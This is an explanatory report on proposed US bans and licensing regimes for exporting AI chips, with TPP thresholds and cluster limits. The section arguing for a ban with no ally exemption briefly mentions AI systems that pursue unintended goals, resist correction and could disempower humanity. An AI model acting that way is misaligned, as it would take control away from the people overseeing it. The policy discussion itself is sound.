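# A US export ban on AI chips with no exemption for allies: which chips, clusters, interconnects and cloud services it would cover

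## How export control works and how computing power is measured

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the matrix arithmetic of AI models quickly. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) do the same job. The United States uses export controls to restrict where companies may send the most powerful of these chips. Export controls forbid certain sales abroad or require the seller to get permission first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls on AI chips, which are set out in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

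Those rules depend on where a chip is going, who will use it there and what for. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, a seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips to China, to companies with a Chinese parent, and to certain other countries from which chips tend to be diverted. Most US allies can buy freely. Under a no-exemption ban, being a US ally would not earn a country an exception. Either nobody abroad could buy the chips, or only countries that met some condition other than alliance could. In the first version, a buyer in Japan would be treated no better than one in China.

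### What the chips do

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. To train one, a developer runs text through the model, measures how wrong its predictions were, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats. Almost all of this work consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. An ordinary processor does a modest number of these operations at once, while an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that do them in parallel.

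Even so, one chip is far too slow for a training run of, say, 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, the accelerator used as an example below, can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 320 years. Ten thousand of them sharing the work perfectly would need less than twelve days. In practice they take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

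Memory is the other constraint. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The standard server version of the H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Training also needs room for intermediate results, several times the size of the model. Engineers therefore split the model and the data across many chips, which exchange results continually. The links that carry this traffic are called the interconnect, and without them even a very large number of H100s could not train a large model in any useful time. On its product page for the H100, NVIDIA lists 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, its own connection between GPUs, against 128 over PCIe, the industry standard. Another network connects the servers to each other.

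Regulators consider large clusters of advanced chips necessary to train the most advanced models, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of a January 2025 BIS rule. An export rule aimed at training therefore has to measure both the computing power of each chip and the combined power of many chips.

### What counts as an export

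*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) explains that the United States has always limited exports by quotas and bans because the Constitution forbids Congress to tax them. Controls were mostly a wartime measure until 1949, when Congress set up a lasting peacetime system to protect domestic supply, further foreign policy and guard national security. That same year, the United States and its main European allies began to coordinate their lists of embargoed goods, since an American embargo on the Soviet bloc would achieve little if the allies sold the same things. A ban on selling to allies is unusual partly because they joined the system as partners in withholding goods from others.

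AI accelerators are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department licenses most such goods, while the State Department licenses munitions. Commerce gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which, unlike its predecessors, has no expiry date.

The law covers more than the first shipment out of the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* distinguishes three kinds of movement, which are easiest to see by following one machine:

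- A supplier in California ships a server of eight H100s to a data-centre company in Singapore. This is an **export**.
- The company later moves the server to its site in Malaysia. Sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another is a **reexport**.
- The Malaysian site sells the server to a firm down the road, or keeps it and puts it to a different use. A change of end user or end use within one foreign country is an **in-country transfer**.

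If the server is routed through a third country, the law still treats the shipment as an export to its final destination. The definition of an export is broader for technology and source code, because showing them to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country.

US export controls apply to the item, so they can bind a foreign company that reexports a chip even if the company has no American owner, staff or premises. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover everything on US soil, American-made goods wherever they are, and foreign-made goods with enough controlled American content (for most goods and destinations, more than a quarter of the value). Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover some goods that foreigners make with American technology or tools.

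All these items are "subject to the EAR", the term for everything BIS could control. BIS warns in the regulations that the term does not necessarily mean an item needs a licence. For example, an H100 going to a Norwegian university is subject to the EAR but needs no licence under the present country rules. With a no-exemption ban, BIS would use much more of its authority to control these items.

### Licences, exceptions, presumptions and bans

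Where a licence requirement applies, the seller must apply to BIS and wait for approval before shipping the chip. BIS decides the application under the review policy it has published for that kind of case. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it.

The two policies differ widely in practice. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of the Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and of comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Sellers still needed a licence and had to certify, among other things, that American customers would suffer no delay, that shipments to China and Macau would not exceed half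 of what US customers had received, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had checked the chips. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval. A presumption of denial therefore limits exports partly by discouraging applications.

*License Exceptions*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes a licence exception as a standing authorisation to ship, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise require a licence. A seller who meets the conditions doesn't have to apply. BIS can reach much the same result by writing the licence requirement more narrowly. The November 2026 rule, for example, requires licences for five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil, but leaves out buyers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States,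 provided that the seller files reports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, calls this an exclusion.

Under an outright ban, exporters could not apply for a licence and officials could not grant one. This is the main difference from a presumption of denial, and it matters most for allies. Even under the strictest presumption, officials could still let a research centre in Britain buy chips. How long a ban would last depends on who wrote it. BIS made its January 2026 change as a final rule without first inviting public comment, as the 2018 Act allows, and it could lift its own ban just as fast. A ban in a statute would stand until Congress changed it.

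An exemption for allies can therefore take the form of a licence exception, an exclusion, or a lenient review policy that applies only to friendly countries. A rule called a ban that reviewed Japanese applications case by case would, for most purposes, exempt Japan. A ban with no exemption for allies has to avoid all three.

### Teraflops, and why the figure moves

Drafters need a measure of computing power to specify which chips a rule covers. The common one is the teraflop (TFLOPS), which is a trillion arithmetic operations a second. By industry convention, multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a total counts as two operations. Chipmakers use TOPS instead for chips that work on whole numbers.

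A figure for a chip's computing power means little without the precision, which is the number of binary digits, or bits, the chip uses for each number. A weather simulation may need 64 bits to keep small errors from growing. Neural networks work with much less precise numbers, and most of their arithmetic now uses 16 or 8 bits. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less traffic to and from memory, so the same chip can process more of them per second. NVIDIA's specification lists the H100 at 67 teraflops at 32 bits and 3,958 at 8 bits, which is 59 times as many.

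Part of that ratio is marketing, because the 8-bit and 16-bit figures assume "sparsity", a technique in which half of the model's parameters, in a regular pattern, are zero and the chip skips the multiplications that involve them. Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them. Without sparsity, the figures are half as high, according to a footnote in an earlier datasheet from NVIDIA (2024). Engineers call these lower figures "dense". The H100's dense figure at 16 bits is about 989 teraflops, while the specification lists 1,979.

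This makes a plain teraflop threshold unworkable. Suppose a law banned the export of any chip "above 1,000 teraflops". It would cover the H100 if it counted sparse 16-bit or dense 8-bit performance, both 1,979 teraflops, but not if it counted dense 16-bit performance. The chip's 32-bit performance is far below the threshold.

### Total processing performance

In 2006 the US government replaced its earlier measure of computing power, "composite theoretical performance", with another formula. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), an interagency group found that the old formula could not keep up with changes in computer design and rated systems made of cheap, widely available processors as highly as specialised supercomputers of much greater military interest.

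For AI chips the legal measure is total processing performance (TPP), which deals with the problem of precision by building it in. The rule text in the Federal Register (2025) defines it as

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions a second. Datasheets count each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the teraflop figure that the maker prints. Bit length is the number of bits in the longest number going into the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, their scores add up. Only dense figures count. If different precisions give different results, the highest one is the chip's TPP.

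The H100 figures below are for the SXM version, the one that mounts directly on a server board:

| Precision | TFLOPS as NVIDIA lists them | Dense TFLOPS | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit (matrix units) | 67 | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |
| 32-bit | 67 | 67 | 32 | 2,144 |
| 16-bit | 1,979 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| 8-bit | 3,958 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

The H100's TPP is therefore about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 in the rule's worked example. The last two rows match because halving the bit length doubles the chip's speed, and multiplying by the bit length cancels the gain. A maker cannot lower a chip's score by advertising a different precision, and the score does not jump when a customer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. BIS used the same definition in its January 2026 rule on the H200.

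TPP depends on the manufacturer's paperwork because it is calculated from the highest performance the manufacturer claims. NVIDIA's earlier datasheet rounded the H100's 16-bit figure up to 2,000 sparse teraflops, which gives a TPP of 16,000. That one per cent difference makes no legal difference for the H100, but it could for a chip designed to fall just under a legal threshold. The product name alone doesn't determine TPP either, because versions of the same chip can perform differently. The same datasheet lists the H100 for ordinary expansion slots at 1,600 sparse teraflops, which gives a TPP of 12,800.

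A more serious weakness is that TPP measures only theoretical peak arithmetic performance. Another variant, the H100 NVL, has a TPP of about 13,400, some 15 per cent below the SXM version, but has more memory (94 gigabytes against 80) and higher memory bandwidth (3.9 terabytes a second against 3.35). The NVL may well be the better chip for tasks limited mainly by memory speed, as generating answers with a trained model often is. BIS partly recognised this in the January 2026 rule, which set a limit on memory bandwidth as well as on TPP.

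Under the law, the aggregate TPP of a shipment, a data centre or a group of linked data centres is the sum of the TPP scores of its chips. In the November 2026 rule, aggregate TPP determines when a data centre is supplying "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so exceeding the threshold takes at least 758 of them.

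## The case for a ban that exempts no ally

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres in the United States. It would also ban exports of AI hardware to any country, allied or not, that lacks safeguards like those it would require of the United States. The bill appears to come closer to a no-exemption ban than any other in Congress.

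### Why an ally would get no exception

The sponsors want the ban to "stop a global race" in which countries compete to automate away hundreds of millions of jobs, or to build an AI "that destroys the planet", according to a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

They don't explain how the export ban would do this, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. If Congress halts construction in Virginia, the companies that meant to build there will still have their money and their chips on order. If Norway is exempt from the export ban, they can build in Norway instead, and the halt will have moved the data centres without reducing their number. Banning exports to more countries helps little as long as some country with enough electricity remains exempt. Present law would allow such a move to many countries,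 since most allies can buy chips freely.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, argue more fully for leaving nobody out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. "For a halt to be effective, it must extend to all countries," they write. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years if China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere. These rough 2025 figures reflect how far behind other developers were when most of the world could buy American chips, so an effective export ban would presumably lengthen the delays.

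The argument also holds that the danger is the same wherever someone builds the system. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about misalignment, meaning an AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend and cannot correct. A well-meaning laboratory in Canada could lose control of such a system just as one in China could. Alliance is then the wrong test, because it tells you about a government's intentions and nothing about whether its engineers can control what they build. Someone who worries more about an enemy using AI to design weapons would reach a different conclusion, since a friendly government is much less likely to do that. I suspect

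 that much of the disagreement over exempting allies comes down to which of these dangers people have in mind.

Scher and colleagues reject a system that works only most of the time, because they think the world could not live with even one superintelligence built outside an agreement. They compare the problem with nuclear weapons. Most observers credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states low. India, Pakistan and Israel still built weapons without signing it, and North Korea built them after leaving, but the world has lived with those exceptions.

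The same reasoning applies to the United States. If an American laboratory could also lose control, a ban that kept the chips at home while construction continued there would only concentrate the danger. The bill and the draft agreement both combine export limits with a halt at home. An export ban alone would need a different justification, such as saving scarce chips for American customers.

An export ban can slow countries that have agreed to nothing, which partly answers the common objection that a country that pauses by itself just falls behind. It also partly answers two people quoted in the bill's own findings, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who attached a similar condition. How much a ban slows other countries depends on whether they can get chips elsewhere. Scher and colleagues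 point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and that two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. They also acknowledge that China has its own growing supply chain. An export ban does nothing about chips already running abroad, which is why their draft would give governments 120 days to find and register every sizeable cluster.

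### Section 4, clause by clause

The export ban is section 4 of S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and takes up about a page.

Subsection (a) defines the goods, which it calls computing infrastructure hardware, as "semiconductors, integrated circuits, and products containing integrated circuits", and gives computers, networking equipment and data storage systems as examples. It sets no threshold in teraflops or TPP, so the definition covers an H100 but also a hard drive, a dishwasher with a control chip and a cooling pump with an electronic controller.

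The definition's breadth is an advantage because a cluster needs switches and storage as well as accelerators, and because no chipmaker could escape the definition by designing a product just below a threshold. But it covers only physical goods, so it excludes chip designs, software and trained models. Section 4 also does not mention renting computing power.

Subsection (a) also uses the definitions of export, reexport and in-country transfer in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the ban could apply again if a server is resold abroad.

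Under subsection (b), the Secretary of Commerce "shall prohibit" these movements for certain uses, to or in any country without comparable laws, and to any person in such a country. The ban would start the day the bill becomes law, with no grace period for companies with signed contracts. The Secretary could not grant licences or waivers, and only Congress could change these terms.

The bill would restrict hardware based on where it goes, regardless of who owns it. It would treat an American cloud company equipping its own site in Ireland the same as an Irish competitor. The November 2026 rule, by contrast, excludes American-owned buyers. The bill's approach makes sense given the worry about construction moving abroad, since American companies would probably be the first to move.

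Subsection (c) limits the ban to chips used in an AI data centre or "otherwise in the training or deployment of artificial intelligence models at scale", so dishwashers could still be exported. Deployment means running a finished model for its users, so the ban could still cover a site that only ran models to answer customers' questions.

The drafting leaves a gap here. Section 3, which halts construction at home, defines an AI data centre, but it does so only for "this section", and section 4 has no definition of its own. Commerce or a court would probably borrow the one in section 3. Under that definition, a site or group of connected sites under common ownership or control counts if it meets either of two tests:

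- Its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale".
- It has a power capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, and its design allows either 20 kilowatts or more to a single server rack or liquid cooling of the hardware.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20 megawatts could power at most about 28,000 of them, and fewer once the rest of the servers and the cooling are included. A much smaller site could still qualify by meeting the first test. The second test doesn't mention AI, so a large liquid-cooled supercomputer used for weather forecasting would meet it.

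The bill also does not define "at scale". The term clearly covers a company training a language model on 50,000 accelerators, but it might also cover a university using 64 of them or a bank that runs a chatbot for its customers.

End-use rules are also harder to enforce than chip thresholds. A customs officer can look up the performance of an H100 but cannot tell from the box whether the buyer will simulate the climate or train a language model. Similarly, a seller of ordinary parts who ships 10,000 network switches to a distributor in Frankfurt may not know who will end up with them. Section 4 sets no standard for how much a seller must find out and contains no penalties of its own, so Commerce would have to fill these gaps by regulation or rely on existing export law.

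The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), dated 4 June, repeats sections 3 and 4 of the Senate text word for word, including the definition that applies only to section 3. Ocasio-Cortez did not add a threshold or define "at scale" in the more than two months between the two texts.

### Whether any ally could qualify

To escape the ban, a country needs statutes or regulations "comparable" to the laws that section 3 demands of Congress. Those laws would have to do the following:

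- have the government review and approve AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- make sure that workers benefit from AI and robotics, through policies to prevent job displacement and a sharing of the wealth with the public;
- ensure that new data centres do not raise utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment;
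- let local communities approve or reject new data centres;
- deny those data centres government subsidies and require union jobs with strong labour standards.

Japan could therefore escape the ban by legislating. Section 4 would let China do the same, although the existing licence requirements for China would remain.

Probably no country qualifies today. The United States doesn't, since the moratorium would last until Congress passed such laws. The European Union's AI Act has no rule on data-centre subsidies or union jobs, so EU members would need other laws to cover these, or a generous reading of "comparable". For now, S. 4214 would work much like a worldwide ban on hardware for large-scale AI.

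The generous reading is a real possibility because the bill doesn't say who would judge foreign laws, what procedure they would follow or whether a country must match every item. The Secretary of Commerce, who must impose the ban, would presumably decide. A Secretary who disliked the ban could declare most European countries' laws comparable, which would amount to an exemption for allies. A strict one might refuse a country with excellent safety rules because it subsidised a single data centre.

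The test also departs from the argument for exempting no country, because a country can qualify by enacting the safeguards without halting construction. If South Korea enacted them while Congress was still debating, American companies could not build at home, but they could ship accelerators to South Korea and build there. That may satisfy the sponsors, since Sen. Bernie Sanders's office describes the ban as one on countries without safeguards, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks that no known safeguard can control a superintelligence.

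### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a second bill, which is harsher on AI developers but vaguer about exports. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of it, says the bill would prohibit any AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the prohibitions could get up to 20 years in prison.

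Export controls appear only at the end of the summary. US policy would be to pursue international agreements, "allied coordination, and policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The September announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders uses the same wording. Neither document mentions a direct export ban, a list of hardware or a threshold, and the sponsors would probably have mentioned a ban if they had proposed one. A statement of policy leaves the choice of controls to later officials, who could exempt every ally. The reference to allied coordination suggests the sponsors expect to work with allies, at least at first.

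The bill would also require the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without such an agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This supports regulating American companies but doesn't address the worry that foreign ones would carry on.

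Neither bill is likely to become law soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the September bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. S. 4214 goes further on exports, and its chances are presumably no better.

### A design with numbers

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a proposed treaty led by the United States and China, shows what S. 4214 might look like with thresholds. It measures capacity in "H100-equivalents", each equal to 990 teraflops at 16 bits, or a TPP of 15,840. Any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents (a TPP of 253,440) is a "covered chip cluster", which must stay in a registered facility under monitoring. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit and so are not covered, but three in the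 same building are.

Chips in separate places also count as one cluster if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if the owner connects them to work on the same task. Scher and colleagues chose that speed because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people would not exceed it by accident.

The draft's 16-chip limit is based on the training runs it is meant to prevent. It prohibits runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². Sixteen H100s using 8-bit arithmetic and running half the time do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, they would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster just under the limit could therefore complete a small run in secret, but a prohibited one would take more than two years.

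Scher and colleagues also considered cost and detection when setting the limit at 16 H100s. That many cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own them, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. They call their numbers best guesses and would consider lowering the limit to eight. Even 16 is very low by the standards of present US law, since the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP is about 47 times as high.

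Thresholds like this also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years 16 chips could do what had taken 144. Their draft therefore lets the head of its technical body make an immediate 30-day change to the cluster limit in an emergency, which the United States or China can veto. A limit written into an American statute would stay the same until Congress voted to change it.

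The draft bases access to chips on membership, with a presumption of approval for transfers between members and a presumption of denial for transfers to anyone else. An American ally that refused to sign would lose access, while China, as a founding member, would keep it. Scher and colleagues hope this will give countries a reason to join. They would let non-members rent monitored chips by default, but suggest that governments could stop that too.

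The two designs treat the same shipments quite differently:

| Shipment from the United States | Section 4 of S. 4214 | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s to a Norwegian university for climate modelling | No ban, provided the site is not an AI data centre | Presumption of approval if Norway has joined, of denial if not |
| H100s for a large AI data centre in China | Ban applies until China has comparable laws | Presumption of approval, with monitoring |
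| Advanced chips for network switches in a Japanese AI data centre | Ban applies until Japan has comparable laws | Free if Japan has joined; otherwise needs authorisation |
| Chipmaking machines for a South Korean factory | No ban, because the machines' use is making chips | Needs US and Chinese consent even if South Korea has joined |

The last row points to a weakness in S. 4214. Unless another rule stopped it, a country cut off from American accelerators could still import American chipmaking tools and make its own accelerators. Scher and colleagues restrict the tools more tightly than the chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones after its government has left the agreement.

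The draft contains many numbers but no firm threshold for a single chip. It leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex that nobody has written. Its drafters concede that no clear line separates AI chips from others and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### No bill yet joins a threshold to a worldwide ban

No bill or published proposal appears to combine a teraflop threshold for chips with a ban on exporting them to any country. The bills that restrict powerful chips do so only for particular destinations. The AI OVERWATCH Act, S. 4456, would require licences for "certain integrated circuits", according to its official title. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the Act would write into law the prohibition on selling the most capable chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, to foreign adversaries. Commerce would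 also have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a licence to export advanced AI chips to a country of concern.

Under the U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025), companies seeking a licence to sell advanced AI chips to countries of concern would have to certify that American buyers had priority. Protecting American supply could in principle justify limits on sales to allies as well, but the Act would cover only sales to countries of concern.

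Anyone who wants a worldwide ban with a threshold must therefore assemble the definition from existing rules. BIS already measures single chips by TPP and groups of chips by aggregate TPP, and the draft agreement has a test for when separate machines form one cluster. The wording of the ban can come from Section 4 of S. 4214, which would apply to every foreign country if its comparable-laws test were removed. The single-chip threshold is the hardest part to borrow, because BIS chose its thresholds for a system in which most allies can still buy chips.

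## The case for licensing every country instead of banning exports

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried a middle course between free sale to allies and a ban. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but waived the requirement or promised approval for most buyers. BIS never enforced the rule. In March 2026 the press reported on a Trump administration draft that would have put more sales to allies under review, and the administration withdrew it the same month. Supporters of this approach want the US government to control the world's supply of AI chips while still letting most buyers have them.

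### Why a friendly buyer would need a licence

BIS argued that exporting advanced models, or the chips to make them, raises the risk of theft or diversion even when the buyer has been vetted and the country is an ally with strong export controls of its own. Chinese companies had already used subsidiaries in countries the controls didn't cover to buy restricted chips. Requiring a licence for every sale lets BIS attach conditions to any of them and learn where the chips are, who has them and what they are for.

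BIS stopped short of a ban partly because foreign companies might find good uses for AI that American ones would miss. It also thought American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead, and to store models there to serve foreign customers well. BIS counted such sites as part of American leadership, but S. 4214 would block chip exports to an American company's data centre in Ireland.

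BIS wrote mainly about hostile use, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also hoped that spreading the technology in stages would leave time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the biggest clusters appeared around the world. But a French laboratory could still have bought as many chips as it could afford, so the rule would have done little about accidents in friendly countries.

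### The AI Diffusion Rule, step by step

The licence requirement applied to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and to some less powerful chips with high performance relative to their area. The treatment of each sale depended on where the buyer was and where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters.

BIS favoured 18 places: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. It chose them because their governments had acted to prevent diversion and it expected their companies to use AI in ways that served common interests. Formal alliance was not the test, since the list included neutral Ireland but left out Poland, Portugal and Greece, which are all in NATO.

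A company with both its site and its headquarters in these places or the United States could use a licence exception to buy any number of chips. It first had to certify, once, that without BIS's permission it would not do any of the following:

- pass the chips to users or uses that US law prohibits;
- send them to a company based outside the favoured group;
- rent them to such a company for training the most advanced models.

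The seller had to file this certificate with BIS if the buyer was receiving chips equivalent to about 16,000 H100s. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) announced "no restrictions" on sales to the 18, a slight overstatement given those promises.

By contrast, BIS would still presume denial of export licenses for China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and for Macau. The same presumption would apply to companies headquartered in any of these places, wherever they operated.

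Everyone else, from India and Poland to Kenya, fell in between. A buyer in this middle group could receive chips with a combined TPP of 26.9 million each year without a licence. Above that, sellers had to apply, and BIS would presume approval until the country reached a national cap of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. After that it would refuse. Dividing by the H100's TPP shows how large the cap was:

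**790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s**

A government that promised to protect the chips in line with US security interests could have its cap doubled. Companies could also apply to become "validated end users", which meant accepting strict security conditions in return for much larger purchases that did not count against the national cap. The main limits were as follows:

| Limit for the middle group | TPP | In H100s |
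|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| National cap with government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| One national validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The figures are so close to round numbers of H100s that BIS probably started with a number of chips and converted it to TPP. Because the legal limit is in TPP, a country could buy only half as many chips if each were twice as powerful.

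BIS set the limits for national validated companies about 12 months, or one chip generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced training to need. Companies from the United States and the favoured countries could get a second kind of validation, called universal, which let them build almost anywhere. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their computing power inside the favoured group and could put no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could therefore have placed 70,000 in India, which is more than India's national cap.

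The national cap was tight for a country that wanted its own AI industry, but it left room for large training runs. The rule also controlled exports of a model's weights (its trained parameters) if the model was unpublished and had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A country that put its whole cap into one cluster and ran the chips at half their dense 16-bit peak would have reached 10²⁶ operations in about 47 days. A buyer with only the small-order allowance would have needed nearly four years. BIS meant the caps to permit any model "short of the frontier", so they would have kept a country behind the leaders without holding its models below a fixed level of danger.

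### Objections, and how well the replies hold up

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an assessment by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the rule a "sweeping, interventionist framework" that governs who may buy chips, where buyers may put them and how they must secure them. Industry and US partners and allies protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

One complaint was that compliance was burdensome. For a large sale to Poland, the seller needed a firm purchase order before it could apply for a license, and BIS would generally give it a year to ship. A validated company had to meet the security standard that the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and outside assessors had to certify this every year. The company also had to account for its chips twice a year and show that it did not depend on advanced AI chips or networking equipment from Chinese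 companies.

The White House replied that the overwhelming majority of orders, especially those from universities and medical institutions, were small enough to need no licence. A university ordering 200 H100s directly from the manufacturer would indeed have needed none, but the small-order exception did not cover sales through distributors, which small buyers often rely on. Even a direct buyer had to sign a certificate, and the seller had to send BIS a copy.

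Lost sales are a harder problem, because a country that has used up its cap may turn to China for more chips. But the rule left room for growth. Several validated companies could operate in one country, each with up to 320,000 H100s by 2027, so the cap mainly limited companies that could not or would not meet the security conditions. BIS hoped the caps would push companies to seek validation. The weak point is that a national validated company also needed an arrangement between its government and Washington, so a Polish company could meet all of BIS's conditions and still have to wait for the two governments to agree.

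Investors also had little idea what limits would apply after the first three years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) presents the three years of limits as a roadmap that gives industry predictability. The bureau set no figures for later years, citing changes in security needs, geopolitics and the industry, and planned to review the limits annually. That flexibility makes sense for a regulator, but a company planning a data centre that would open in 2027 and run for a decade or more would have to invest without knowing the later limits.

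Licensing also causes resentment among countries outside the favoured group. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were missing from the list, so a German cloud company would have needed authorisation to move its servers to a Polish subsidiary. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, highlights that every country in the middle group had the same allocation. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same cap as Iceland, which has about 400,000. Defenders can point out that every country in the group could still buy chips, and that governments could double their caps by making an agreement. A ban with no exemptions would at least treat Poland and Germany alike, but Poland would probably still prefer to be able to buy 49,900 H100s.

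BIS never tested these arguments in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. Pillsbury, a law firm, explains that the GAO considered the order not to enforce it to be a rule too, which the law required Commerce to submit to Congress. Commerce had not done so. BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, only in November 2026.

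### The draft of March 2026

By then the Trump administration had considered its own worldwide licence. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported on 6 March that Commerce officials had drafted rules requiring American permission for nearly all exports of AI accelerators. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted buyers mainly by country, the draft would have sorted them mainly by order size, so allies would have come under review too.

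The draft measured orders in GB300s, a newer Nvidia chip that is more than twice as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Bloomberg reported, according to the market research firm TrendForce, that shipments of up to 1,000 would have gone through a fairly simple review, with some exemptions. For one company to own more than 200,000 in one country, the host government would have had to take part. Washington would have approved such sales only to allies that gave strict security commitments and made "matching" investments in American AI infrastructure. The draft did not say how much investment would count as matching.

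Press reports differ on the orders in between. 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that buyers would need clearance from Commerce before applying for a licence, and would have to disclose their business activities and accept possible inspections by American officials. Commerce denied that it was bringing back the AI Diffusion Rule. It said it was discussing how to formalise the approach behind its agreements with Middle Eastern countries, under which it had already moved chip exports forward.

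Licensing by order size would have been less insulting than the AI Diffusion Rule, since a Polish buyer and a German one with the same order would have faced similar checks. But it would have meant more paperwork for close allies, who had needed only a certificate under that rule. Even the smallest orders might have required some paperwork. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai expected the exemptions to be licence exceptions with strict conditions, so that buyers still could not purchase freely.

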